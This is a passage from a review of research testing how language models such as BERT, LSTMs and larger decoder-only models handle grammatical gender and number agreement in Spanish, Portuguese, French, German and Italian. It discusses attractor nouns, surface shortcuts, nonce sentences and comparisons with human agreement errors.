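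The large BERTimbau was 0.03 more accurate on masculine subjects, and the base Galician model was 0.03 more accurate on feminine ones. The other models were roughly even. The large and base versions of BERTimbau shared the same training text, and so did the two Galician models, but only one model in each pair had a noticeable bias. Word frequencies in the training text therefore can't fully explain the difference within each pair. But a gap of 0.03 with so few adjectives could easily be chance.

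### Predicative complements

The hardest set in Táboas García and Wanner's collection tested predicative complements, such as "abierta" in "El conserje dejó la puerta abierta". Even without an attractor, it was somewhat harder than their other tests of predicative adjectives and participles. With an attractor, as in the sentence about the volunteers who helped the refugees and fell ill, even the strongest models had serious difficulty. Salamandra, which did very well on almost everything else, struggled with it in all four languages and scored 0.52 in Russian.

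Most of the other versions with attractors were not much harder than the plain versions, and some models did better on them. This is more impressive than it sounds, because the attractor versions leave out the wrong forms that are easy to reject.

Complements are probably hard because the model has to work out which noun the adjective describes. After "está" (is), the adjective describes the subject, but a complement can describe either the subject or the object, depending on the verb. "Abierta" (open) agrees with the object, the door that the janitor left open, whereas "enfermas" (ill) agrees with the subject, the volunteers who fell ill. A model that matches adjectives with subjects will get the janitor sentence wrong, and one that matches them with the nearest noun will get the volunteers sentence wrong.

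Another possible reason is that verbs such as "caer" (to fall) appear with adjectives much less often than "estar" (to be) does, so the models' training data would have contained fewer examples of the construction. This is equally compatible with a rule learned only for common constructions and with a collection of separate patterns. A test to distinguish the two would need the same adjectives and nouns in both constructions, with verbs of similar frequency.

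Táboas García and Wanner did not ask native speakers to judge their sentences. This hardly matters for most of the sets, because the correct form is obvious. But people may also make mistakes on complements with attractors, and a human score there would show how much of the difficulty is specific to the models.

### French adjectives and participles

For French, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, took their sentences from a language advice website run by the Office québécois de la langue française, a public body in Quebec. Its articles on usage print correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red. The researchers arranged these into 1,761 minimal pairs on 20 topics, including 100 pairs on adjective agreement and 97 on past participles. Twelve native speakers of Quebec French then picked the grammatical sentence in each pair, and the majority choice became the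 human answer. The scores are in percent:

| | Adjectives | Past participles |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 94.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0 | 94.9 |
| Lucie-7B, specialized in French | 94.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Bloom-560M | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| CamemBERT-large, masked | 65.0 | 48.5 |

The decoder-only models are close to the human majority, and with about 100 pairs per topic, gaps of two or three points are not meaningful. People scored less than 100% because the language office decides what counts as correct, and most speakers sometimes choose differently. The rule for participles is especially awkward. After "avoir" (to have), the participle agrees with the direct object only if the object comes first, so it has a feminine plural ending in "les clés que j'ai perdues" (the keys that I lost) but not in "j'ai perdu les clés" (I lost the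 keys).

CamemBERT's very poor results in the table are not good evidence that it fails at agreement. It is the only masked model there, and the scoring formula uses only the words before each word, which doesn't suit a masked model. CamemBERT's scores on other topics range from 0% to 100%. A model that merely lacked grammar would get about half of the pairs right, so a score of 0% suggests that the method was measuring some other difference between the sentences, such as their length.

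The high scores also call for some caution. Beauchemin and colleagues point out that the advice website is public, so its sentences may be in the models' training text. The adjective pairs also have a single score for gender and number together, so a French model could have trouble with one of them and still do well overall.

### German pronouns and articles

None of these collections tests German adjectives. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) instead tests gender agreement between German nouns and pronouns. In "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that ___ does not work at weekends), the model chooses among "sie" (she), "er" (he) and two recently invented gender-neutral pronouns. The right choice is "sie", because "Tierärztin" is feminine.

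Four of the seven models were masked: two sizes of the German model GBERT, plus mBERT and XLM-R. All seven were nearly perfect on "er" and "sie" when the text mentioned only one person. Accuracy fell sharply when sentences about someone else came before the gap. It averaged 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie" across all models and all conditions with an introductory sentence, and Mewes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two pronouns.

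It's risky to draw conclusions about adjectives from this. "Die Tierärztin" (the female vet) shows gender in both the article and the ending -in, and its grammatical gender matches the person's. A model could succeed by treating the vet as a woman, without any general knowledge of German gender. That wouldn't help with "ein roter Wagen" (a red car) or "ein gelbes Kleid" (a yellow dress), because cars and dresses have no sex. The drop in accuracy also reflects difficulty keeping track of people over several sentences, whereas an attributive adjective is normally right next to its noun.

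*Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) reports a test closer to the adjective problem, though on recurrent networks rather than masked models. The test uses German phrases with an adjective between the article and the noun, such as "der rote Wagen" (the red car). The adjective's ending doesn't reveal the gender, so the network has to connect "der" with "Wagen" across it. Guessing among the three genders gives 33% accuracy. A network that read whole words fell to this level as soon as an adjective was present, but one that read letter by letter could still match the article to the noun.

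That network must have stored something about the gender of individual German nouns and could use it across an intervening word. But the test targeted the article, not the adjective. A direct test for a masked model would hide the adjective in "ein ___ Wagen" and compare "roter" with the neuter form "rotes", using one grammatical case and many nouns whose endings don't reveal their gender.

### One language or many

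In Táboas García and Wanner's tests, BETO and BERTimbau beat mBERT and XLM-R by 0.08 to 0.14, probably because a multilingual model of similar size has to divide its capacity among a hundred languages. Bloom and Salamandra are also multilingual and matched or beat the best single-language models, but they have around 7 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for BETO.

Problems with verbs and articles, not only adjectives, account for some of the gap. mBERT was consistently weak on simple subject-verb agreement. Multilingual models had unexpected trouble with Portuguese articles, where "the" is often "o" or "a". Táboas García and Wanner suggest that the models mistake these single letters for the beginning of a word, perhaps in another language.

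Garcia and Crespo-Otero found no such gap for the gender of Portuguese adjectives, where mBERT scored 0.96, the same as the base BERTimbau and slightly more than the large one. They kept only words that mBERT has as whole tokens. Multilingual vocabularies split more words because they have less room for each language, so excluding split words probably removes some of mBERT's disadvantage. In Galician, mBERT scored 0.04 below the base model on gender and 0.17 below it on verb number.

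An earlier Spanish comparison ranked the models in the opposite order. In 2021, Pérez-Mayos and colleagues wrote 26 sets of Spanish tests on agreement and other matters, such as word order and negation. XLM-R averaged 78.5%, mBERT 72.3% and BETO 67.9%. They suggest that XLM-R benefited from its 53 gigabytes of Spanish text, compared with 16 for BETO. That can't be the full explanation, because BETO scored well above XLM-R in 2025, partly on the same sentences.

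The two studies measured different things. The 2021 averages include many tests unrelated to agreement. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also hid all the words after the target, which may have hurt BETO more than the other models. And they expected the model to rank the incorrect forms as well. After the masculine plural "discos" (records), the model was supposed to rank "usados" first, and to rank "usadas" and "usado", which each have one feature right, above "usada", which has none. Grammar requires only that "usados" rank first, since the other three forms are all wrong.

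The same study found that mBERT and XLM-R handled agreement better in Spanish than in English. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues link this to a hypothesis that models learn syntax more easily in languages with many word endings. The comparison is uneven, however, because the English agreement tests all had other words between the subject and the verb, while the Spanish tests included agreement between neighbouring words, such as "discos usados".

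MultiBLiMP compares single-language and multilingual models on a larger scale, but only decoder-only ones. The single-language Goldfish models were significantly better than Llama3-8B in 39 of 70 languages and worse in 7. Jumelet and colleagues note that multilingual models tend to do worse in languages with little text, but Spanish, Portuguese, French and German all have plenty. Llama3-8B was ahead of Goldfish by 1.7 points in Spanish and 2.5 in Portuguese, and the two were about level in French and German. Training on one language is therefore not an advantage in itself for these four languages. It helped the smaller masked models in some tests, by an amount that depended on the words and the scoring.

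### Gender compared with number

In Garcia and Crespo-Otero's results, every model did better on gender than on number, by 0.01 to 0.14, even though the regular plural in Spanish and Portuguese should make number easier. But they tested gender on adjectives and number on verbs, in different sentences, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the feature or the type of word.

MultiBLiMP includes sentence pairs that test both number and gender agreement on participles. Averaged over the languages with such pairs, Llama3-70B scored 92.1% on number and 91.2% on gender, and Gemma3-27B scored 92.8% and 91.7%. The Goldfish models had a larger gap, with 95.2% on number and 90.9% on gender. Number scores were higher than gender scores, as expected, but they covered 35 languages, while the gender scores covered 26. The averages also include many languages whose gender systems are unlike those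 of Spanish or French.

A fairer comparison would test gender and number in the same gap. In the sentence about the volunteers, a researcher could compare "enfermas" with "enfermos" to test gender, and with "enferma" to test number. Táboas García and Wanner's plain sentences have all of these forms, but the published scores average over them. Even this comparison would slightly favour number, because the verb "cayeron" also marks it.

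## Distance, intervening nouns and surface shortcuts

In ordinary text, an adjective usually agrees with the nearest noun. Most agreeing adjectives are attributive and sit beside their noun, outnumbering predicative ones by about 13 to 1 in Bacon and Regier's data. Even a predicative adjective often has no other noun nearby, as in "La puerta está abierta" (the door is open). A model that always matched the nearest noun would therefore score well without identifying which noun the adjective describes.

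The shortcut fails on the sentence about the volunteers, and it can also fail inside a noun phrase. In "una copa de vino rota" (a broken wine glass), "rota" agrees with the feminine "copa", although the masculine "vino" is closer.

Matching the nearest noun is sometimes correct, though. *Closest conjunct agreement with attributive adjectives* gives the Portuguese phrase "os corações e mentes brasileiras" (Brazilian hearts and minds). The adjective describes both the masculine "corações" and the feminine "mentes", but it is feminine to match "mentes", the nearer noun. Portuguese text therefore contains some evidence for the shortcut, and a fair test has to leave out such phrases or accept the nearest-noun form.

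### Distance, attractors and depth

Long sentences can be hard because many words separate the noun from the adjective, because one of those words is an attractor, or because the adjective's noun has a whole clause attached to it. These often occur together, but it's easy to construct sentences that separate them:

| Sentence | Words between "puerta" and "abierta" | Attractor | Clause in between |
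|---|---|---|---|
| La puerta está casi siempre abierta (the door is almost always open) | 3 | none | no |
| La puerta del garaje está abierta (the garage door is open) | 3 | garaje | no |
| La puerta que pinté está abierta (the door that I painted is open) | 3 | none | yes |
| La puerta que pintó el vecino está abierta (the door that the neighbour painted is open) | 5 | vecino | yes |

A comparison of "La puerta está abierta" with the sentence about the neighbour would change all three at once.

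Linzen and colleagues separated the effects of distance and intervening nouns for English verbs, using an LSTM trained to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. Distance alone had little effect, and accuracy stayed high even when the subject was 15 words away, as long as no noun came in between. For singular subjects, an intervening singular noun raised the error rate only from 0.4% to 0.7%, but an intervening plural noun (an attractor) raised it to 6.5%.

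The error rate also rose with depth. In sentences with exactly one attractor, it was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with one. It reached 25% when the clause had no introductory word such as "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". The clause usually also contains a verb that agrees with the attractor (here "lists"), which adds another misleading cue, so these differences don't measure the effect of depth alone. The network also had special training, and an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

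An intervening word can slightly reduce accuracy even when it isn't an attractor. In *BLiMP* (2019), English models were 3 to 5 points less accurate at matching words like "this" and "these" to a noun when an adjective came between them. English adjectives have no number, so they can't favour the wrong form. But a particular three-word sequence is rarer than a two-word one, so the effect could come from frequency as easily as from distance.

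The attractor's position also matters. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement*, Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer (2023) moved the attractor while keeping the sentence the same length. "Journalists" is next to the verb in "The writer who knows the happy young journalists climbs" but further away in "The writer who knows the journalists the most climbs". They tested 34 English speakers, a decoder-only model and a version of T5 trained to correct grammar. T5 reads a whole sentence before producing text. People and models both made more mistakes when the attractor was close, but the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance, while people still got most sentences right. The human average is somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 70% on the main task, although they report consistent results with everyone included.

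Zacharopoulos and colleagues suspect that the model makes these mistakes because word pairs such as "journalists climbs" are rare, which would be an effect of stored frequencies. But a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would make the same mistakes, so moving the attractor does not distinguish the two explanations.

### Four shortcuts for French participles

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, measured how well a model could handle French agreement using particular shortcuts. They extracted 68,497 sentences from books, all with the same construction as "les offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the offers that the director accepted). The object controls agreement because it precedes the participle, but the two are never adjacent. They tested only number, comparing the plural "acceptées" with the singular "acceptée". They trained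 LSTMs and transformers (the type of network behind BERT and GPT) on the same text from French Wikipedia. All the models processed text from left to right, so none was a masked model.

The table gives each shortcut's accuracy on the whole test and its prediction for "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" (the number of offers that the director accepted), where the correct form is plural.

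| Shortcut | Accuracy | Word used in the example | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the first noun | 69.5% | nombre | singular |
| Match the last noun | 88.6% | directeur | singular |
| Match the last word that shows number | 60.3% | a (has) | singular |
| Match the majority of words that show number | 70.0% | all except "offres" | singular |

Always choosing the singular would score 65%. The LSTMs scored 80.8% and the transformers 93.5%. Matching the last noun before the participle would beat the LSTMs. It probably works so well because the verb's subject is often a pronoun, as in "les offres qu'il a acceptées" (the offers that he accepted), so the object is the last noun.

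Li and colleagues then grouped the sentences by how many of the four shortcuts gave the correct form. As a control, they shuffled the words before the participle, which destroys the grammar but keeps the words.

| Shortcuts that work | Sentences | LSTMs | Transformers | Transformers, shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.9% |
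| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 37.4% |
| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 32.6% |

Nearly half of the sentences are in the top row, where every shortcut works. In the bottom row, the LSTMs do worse than chance, while the transformers still get about three quarters right. Shuffling the words lowers the transformers' accuracy in that row by 41.5 points, so they must have been using word order and not just counting singulars and plurals.

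The shortcuts may not fully explain the LSTMs' poor score. The LSTMs strongly favoured the singular, getting 96.4% of singular participles right but only 51.6% of plural ones. Singular words are more common than plural ones, so when all four shortcuts are wrong, the correct participle is probably plural in most cases. A model that favoured the singular would then do badly in the bottom row even if it ignored every neighbouring noun. The transformers also favoured the singular, though less strongly (98.9% against 83.5%), which makes their 74.1% more impressive.

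Li and colleagues also mention, but did not test, a fifth shortcut, which is to match the noun just before "que". In the example, that noun is "offres", so the shortcut gives the right answer where the other four fail. It would fail on "les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites" (the proposals of the federation that he made), where the noun before "qu'" is singular. The test includes phrases like this, but without a separate score for them we can't tell how much of the 74.1% depends on this shortcut.

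Distance was again a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers' accuracy fell from 95.1% with three or four words between object and participle to 83.1% with thirteen or fourteen. But with only two words between them, it was 88.0%, about the same as with nine or ten. In these sentences the subject comes after the participle, so only "que" and a form of "avoir" (to have) separate the object from the participle. When that form of "avoir" differed in number from the participle, transformers scored 80% and LSTMs 41.9%.

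Li and colleagues also switched the number of the object and the participle in every sentence, which raised the share of plurals from 35% to 65%. The transformers' accuracy fell to 81.3%, whereas replacing the words with random ones of the same class had lowered it only to 92.6%. They had no clear explanation for the difference. Part of it comes from the larger share of plurals, since the original accuracies on singulars and plurals would average 88.9% with the new proportions. Much of the rest may come from the shortcuts, because the switch leaves the other words unchanged. "L'offre que le directeur a acceptée", where every neighbouring word favours the correct form, becomes "les offres que le directeur a acceptées", where "directeur" and "a" favour the wrong one.

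These figures do not apply directly to gender. The French words "a" (has), "ont" (have) and "les" show number but not gender, so a French sentence has fewer gender shortcuts and fewer words that could mislead.

### Gender agreement on French adjectives

*Do LSTMs See Gender?* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2022) tested predicative adjectives, again with an LSTM that read from left to right. In the test phrases, up to eleven genderless words separated the nouns from the adjectives. "La robe est très bleue" (the dress is very blue) has two such words, and "la robe que j'aime beaucoup est bleue" (the dress that I like a lot is blue) has five. Adding words did not lower accuracy, and the results varied more on short phrases than on long ones.

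An attractor did lower accuracy. The table gives accuracies for phrases with at most two added words, and the attractor is the masculine noun "sac" (bag).

| Attractor | Singular subject | Accuracy | Plural subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | la robe est bleue | 98% | les robes sont bleues | 99% |
| Same number as subject | la robe avec le sac est bleue | 91% | les robes avec les sacs sont bleues | 86% |
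| Opposite number | la robe avec les sacs est bleue | over 95% | les robes avec le sac sont bleues | over 95% |

A model that matched the nearest noun would get every phrase with an attractor wrong, so this can't be the LSTM's main strategy. But a model that matched the first noun would get every phrase right. It would also get the right answer for the Spanish sentence about the volunteers who fell ill and the Portuguese one about the boys who played with the girls.

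Sukumaran and colleagues suspect that the LSTM relies on articles, because it did worse when both nouns came with "les", which shows no gender. The results for nouns of opposite number don't fit this well. In "les robes avec le sac sont bleues", the only article that shows gender is "le", which favours the wrong form of the adjective. If the LSTM relied heavily on articles, this should have been one of the hardest cases, yet accuracy was over 95%. More likely, number helped the model identify the noun that the adjective agrees with, since "sont" (are) and "robes" are plural and "sac" is singular. When both nouns are plural, number can't distinguish them. Using the verb's number to find the noun, and then that noun's gender to choose the adjective, is closer to a grammatical rule than copying an article's gender would be.

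An intervening clause does not always cause errors. In the LSTM's other results, the relative clause "que j'aime beaucoup", which contains no noun, did not lower accuracy on gender. On verb number, the same LSTM scored 100% on simple sentences but only 71% when the intervening clause contained a noun, as in "les auteurs que les gardes aiment retournent" (the authors whom the guards like return).

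Some networks of this period failed at gender agreement even when the subject was a single noun. *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models* (2019) tested such subjects with French predicative adjectives. All of its models tracked number on verbs, but only one, an LSTM, adjusted its predictions for the adjective to match the noun's gender.

### Masked models

For a masked model, the nearest visible noun may come after the adjective, so results for left-to-right models may not apply. Bacon and Regier found that BERT's accuracy declined slightly with distance, and also with the number of attractors, which are other nouns whose features differ from the controller's. Accuracy held up well with a few attractors, then fell more steeply as their number grew. But they masked the controller rather than the adjective. When the adjective was masked, as in the Spanish and Portuguese tests,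 attractors caused serious problems mainly with predicative complements. In English, *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) found BERT especially sensitive to attractors.

*MarIA* (2021) lists the top guesses of several Spanish masked models for a few sentences, including "La chica que encontraron en el parque estaba leyendo un libro ___ en el banco" (the girl they found in the park was reading a book ___ on the bench). A masculine word such as "escondido" (hidden) would be correct, because it could describe the book. But the large version of RoBERTa-BNE ranks the masculine "sentado" (sitting) first, ahead of the feminine "sentada". "Sentado" agrees with the book in gender, even though it is the girl who can sit. The smaller version ranks "sentada" above "sentado".

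This looks like attraction, but a general bias toward masculine forms would produce the same prediction. A researcher could distinguish the two by swapping the genders, with a boy reading a "revista" (magazine, feminine), and checking whether the model then gives "sentada" a higher probability than "sentado".

### Attraction errors in people

People also make attraction errors, which psychologists studied long before language models existed. González Alonso, Cunnings and colleagues (2021), in *Gender attraction in sentence comprehension*, tested gender attraction with Spanish predicative adjectives. In "El marco de la puerta era realmente dura" (the door frame was really hard), the feminine "dura" is wrong because "marco" is masculine, but it matches "puerta". When "cuadro" (painting, masculine) replaces "puerta", neither noun matches the adjective.

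In one experiment, 76 native speakers read sentences one word at a time and had a second and a half to judge each sentence. They correctly rejected 93% of the wrong adjectives when neither noun matched the adjective. When the attractor matched, the rate fell to 90% for nouns like "puerta" and 87% for nouns that refer to people. The attractor made no significant difference to judgments of correct sentences, or to ratings given when participants could look at the sentence for as long as they wanted.

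González Alonso and colleagues favour an explanation based on memory. When readers reach "dura", they search memory for a feminine noun that is the subject. "Marco" is the subject but has the wrong gender, and "puerta" has the right gender but isn't the subject, so the search occasionally returns "puerta". In a correct sentence, one noun meets both conditions, so there is little competition. If readers had stored the wrong gender for the whole subject, the attractor should have caused trouble in correct sentences too. On the memory explanation, these readers know the rule but sometimes apply it to the wrong noun.

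*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared the predictions of eleven decoder-only transformers with people's reading times on English verbs. It left out BERT, which also uses the words to the right, because the human readers could not see those words. People read the wrong verb faster when an attractor matches it, but only if the subject is singular. With singular subjects, as in "The slogan on the posters were", all eleven models showed the corresponding effect, and the attractor made the wrong verb about five times as probable on average. Most models also showed a much smaller effect with plural subjects, which did not appear in the human data.

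The resemblance did not hold for relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". People showed the same pattern as before, but the models disagreed with one another and none matched the human results. In ten of the eleven models, an attractor made the correct verb easier to predict after a plural subject, whereas theories of human memory predict that it should be harder. A human-like error in one construction is therefore weak evidence that a model produced it the way people do.

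People and models also differ in German. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, discuss speakers who completed phrases such as "Die Stellungnahme gegen die Demonstrationen" (the position against the demonstrations). The speakers made more errors after "die Demonstrationen" than after "den Demonstrationen", presumably because "die" can also introduce a subject and plural "den" cannot. A German GPT-2 showed nearly the same attraction in both cases. In Russian, people also make errors after singular nouns that look plural, but the models did not reproduce this effect. Turk and Neu suggest that in Russian the look of a word misleads people more easily, while models make more use of the surrounding sentence.

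People also rely on surface forms. In *The interplay of syntax and form in sentence production*, Franck, Vigliocco and colleagues found that visible gender marking in the subject affects the agreement that Spanish, Italian and French speakers produce. Sukumaran and colleagues, by contrast, treat their LSTM's apparent use of articles as a departure from human behaviour.

People who know the rule also make attraction errors, so a model's error rate is more informative than whether it makes any errors. A model that used only the nearest noun would fail almost every time that noun was misleading. Spanish readers lost three to six points under time pressure and nothing measurable without it. The French transformers got 26% of the hardest participles wrong, and the LSTMs got 65% wrong. The LSTMs' error rate is hard to reconcile with a rule that usually works. The transformers' lower rate suggests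 that they use sentence structure but are still strongly influenced by the surrounding words.

It's also harder to excuse a transformer's errors as memory failures. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that it has access to the whole preceding text and isn't subject to human memory limits. Extra time doesn't add computation to a prediction, so there is no equivalent of the untimed test in which the human errors disappeared.

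However, the text that models learn from contains people's attraction errors, and von der Malsburg and Padó raise the possibility that models simply reproduce them. A model could then have the rule and still give the wrong form some probability because writers use it. This may matter for French participles, since even the native speakers in Quebec did not always follow the official rule. Counting the errors in the training text would show how many of a model's mistakes it could have learned this way, but von der Malsburg and Padó leave that for future work.

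## Nonsense sentences and rare words

A model that knows which words usually go together can often choose the right form despite an attractor. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava et al., 2018) gives the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". A model could choose the plural "bark" here because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject. Researchers can remove this cue by testing sentences whose words have probably never occurred together. If the model still chooses the right form, stored word combinations can't be the reason.

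The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, but English speakers know that "sleeps" would be wrong in it. Grammatical but meaningless sentences like this are called nonce sentences.

### How to build a nonce sentence

Gulordava and colleagues took real sentences from annotated text and replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical features. They left articles, pronouns and prepositions unchanged. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model should give "finds" a higher probability than "find". They made nine versions of each sentence.

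The same procedure could turn the Spanish sentence about the volunteers into this:

| Las | voluntarias | que | ayudaron | a | los | refugiados | cayeron | enfermas / *enfermos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las | cucharas | que | cantaron | a | los | tejados | durmieron | redondas / *redondos |
| the.F.PL | spoon.F.PL | that | sang | to | the.M.PL | roof.M.PL | slept | round.F.PL / round.M.PL |

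Presumably nobody has written "the spoons that sang to the roofs slept round" before, so the model can't rely on a remembered phrase. The relative frequency of feminine "redondas" and masculine "redondos" still matters, but always choosing the more common form would score only about 50% on a test with equal numbers of masculine and feminine answers.

The procedure leaves in place other cues that the first noun is feminine, namely "las" and the ending of "cucharas". A model that copied the gender of the first article would therefore pass. Nonce sentences are a good test of the stored-frequency explanation, but they can't rule out reliance on nearby cues unless they also contain an attractor and no helpful article.

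### Recurrent networks

Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTMs on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, using about 90 million words per language. They tested only number because no other agreement feature occurs in all four languages, and they required at least three words between the controller and the target. The table gives percentage accuracies.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
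|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonce sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five-word windows, nonce | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Counts of phrases up to five words, nonce | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Always the more common form, nonce | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

The last two rows represent the simplest form of the stored-frequency explanation, and they score far below the full LSTM in every language. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) draws the strong conclusion that the networks must extract fairly abstract syntactic rules.

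The third row is a reason for caution. An LSTM limited to five words at a time scored 78% in Italian and nearly 86% in Russian, even though the controller was often outside that window. Some of the words between the controller and the target must have shown the number. In the Italian phrase "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" (a useless but at least festive and youthful film), the controller in the test is "inutile" and the target is "giovanile", but "festivo" is closer to the target and also singular. Random replacement preserves such cues because each new word has the same features as the one it replaces.

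For gender, Hahn and Baroni used a milder test in *Tabula nearly rasa*, with Italian phrases that make sense but whose adjective and noun never occur together in the training text. In "il congeniale candidato" and "la congeniale candidata" (the congenial candidate), the adjective between the article and the noun is the same for both genders, so the network has to match the article to the noun itself. An LSTM that read letter by letter preferred the right article in 93.1% of 15,005 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One that read whole words scored 97.4%, but only on the roughly 64% of pairs whose words were all in its vocabulary.

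These scores rule out memorization of the whole phrase, but the networks could still have memorized "il candidato", which is presumably common without the adjective, or learned to match "il" with nouns ending in -o. Hahn and Baroni also tested adjectives as targets, in phrases like "la meno aliena" (the less alien one), and their networks were right at least 98.9% of the time. But this test had only 88 pairs, and the article two words before the adjective already shows the gender.

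German nouns are a harder test because their endings are a less helpful guide to gender. Hahn and Baroni kept familiar combinations in this test and compared the networks with a simple count of which article most often came before the exact phrase in training. With no adjective, the count did about as well as the letter-based LSTM. With an adjective in between, the count fell to chance, while the word-based LSTM was the most accurate of all on phrases within its vocabulary. Neither LSTM, therefore, can have relied only on remembered phrases.

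### BERT on nine English structures

Goldberg tested BERT on the English nonce sentences from Gulordava and colleagues. The base version got 83% of 383 pairs right and the large version 80%. The LSTM got 74%, but unlike BERT, it didn't see the words after the verb. With one attractor, the BERT scores were 81% and 75%, but on only 63 pairs. Goldberg took the results as a sign of real syntactic generalization.

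Lasri and colleagues ran a much larger test and reached a less favourable conclusion. For nine English sentence structures, they generated sets of 10,000 nonce sentences, half singular and half plural. Any noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. They published the accuracies only as graphs, so the last column below describes them in words. The middle column gives Goldberg's scores for BERT-base on meaningful sentences with the same structures.

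| Structure, with an example | Meaningful sentences | Nonce sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: The boy laughs | 100% | little loss |
| Second of two joined verbs: The boy smiles and laughs | 89% | little loss |
| Inside a relative clause: The mouse that the cats chase runs | 95% | little loss |
| The same without "that": The mouse the cats chase runs | 79% | little loss |
| After a verb like "know": The boy knows the girls play | 83% | large loss |
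| Across a prepositional phrase: The plate near the glasses breaks | 85% | near chance |
| Across a subject relative clause: The cat that chases the mice runs | 84% | near chance |
| Across an object relative clause: The mouse that the cats chase runs | 89% | near chance |
| The same without "that": The mouse the cats chase runs | 86% | near chance |

("The mouse that the cats chase runs" appears twice because it contains two tests: "chase" has to agree with "cats", and "runs" with "mouse".)

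The last four structures all have an attractor, and the first five don't. The exception among those five may arise because BERT treats the words after "The boy knows" as an object, as in "The boy knows the mathematics lessons". When Lasri and colleagues inserted "that", accuracy on the nonce sentences recovered.

To find out which words mattered, they then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Replacing the subject had little effect, which is surprising if BERT relies on associations like the one between dogs and barking, because a new subject should break them. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the verb being tested or the words just before it. In "The mouse that the cats chase runs", replacing "chase" with another plural verb should not affect the choice of "runs", yet changes in that position lowered accuracy considerably. BERT's accuracy across attractors therefore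 seems to depend partly on familiar sequences of neighbouring words. The effect of the verb itself fits Newman and colleagues' finding that models inflect likely verbs better than unlikely ones.

Every intervening noun in the nonce set has the wrong number, which may make the set harder than the meaningful one, apart from any effect of meaning. Two of the nine generated examples that Lasri and colleagues print contain errors. "The bombings that the tune picks flows" has "flows" as the correct form, although "bombings" is plural, and "The decrees the cage examine happen" should have "examines". These errors may be only in the printed table. If the generated sentences have them too, they would push accuracy toward chance on object relative clauses, but not on the other two structures with attractors, whose printed examples are correct.

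Near-chance accuracy is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's 81%. Sampling error on 63 pairs is about ten points either way, too little to explain the gap. Goldberg's sentences may have been easier because they came from real text and kept more clues to number. Some test the second of two joined verbs, where the first verb already shows the number, and many have more words after the target. In the sentences from Lasri and colleagues, often only the subject noun shows the number, because "the" is the same in the singular and plural.

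Articles may also explain why random replacements hurt performance so little in the French participle test by Li and colleagues. In "les offres que le directeur a acceptées", "les" remains after the replacement and still marks the object as plural.

### Nonsense is hard for people too

One reply to these results is that meaningless sentences also confuse people who certainly know the rule. When Gulordava and colleagues tested native speakers on their Italian sentences, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the originals to 88.4% on the nonce versions, a loss of 6.1 points. The LSTM lost 6.6 points. This suggests that a loss of that size is very weak evidence of whether a model has the rule.

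Some of the loss comes from ambiguity. The Italian test includes adjectives separated from their noun by a prepositional phrase, and one nonce version is "orto di regolamenti davvero pedonale" (orchard of rules, truly pedestrian). The official answer is singular, to match the orchard. Both the speakers and the LSTM preferred the plural "pedonali", which is also grammatical because the adjective can describe the rules. In a normal sentence, the reader could tell from the meaning which noun the adjective describes. On this construction, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 79.4% for the speakers and from 98.5% to 76.9% for the LSTM when the sentences were nonsense.

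Replacing words at random could make agreement ambiguous in Spanish sentences with predicative complements. For example, "El conserje dejó la puerta abierta" (the janitor left the door open) could become "El tenedor miró la nube cansada" (the fork looked at the cloud tired). "Cansado" would be equally grammatical, since the fork could be the tired one. A test of complements with nonsense sentences would have to keep the original verb or use verbs that allow only one reading.

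This objection applies less to English verbs. In "The gift in the origins reflects", the verb can only agree with "gift". *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* compares BERT with 270 people on the same nine structures. The participants chose between the correct and incorrect versions of each sentence. They did worse on nonsense in every structure except the simplest, and attractors made the drop in accuracy larger. But when there was an attractor, BERT's accuracy generally dropped more than theirs. People also had trouble with some complex sentences that had no attractor, especially with verbs inside a relative clause, where BERT's accuracy dropped less.

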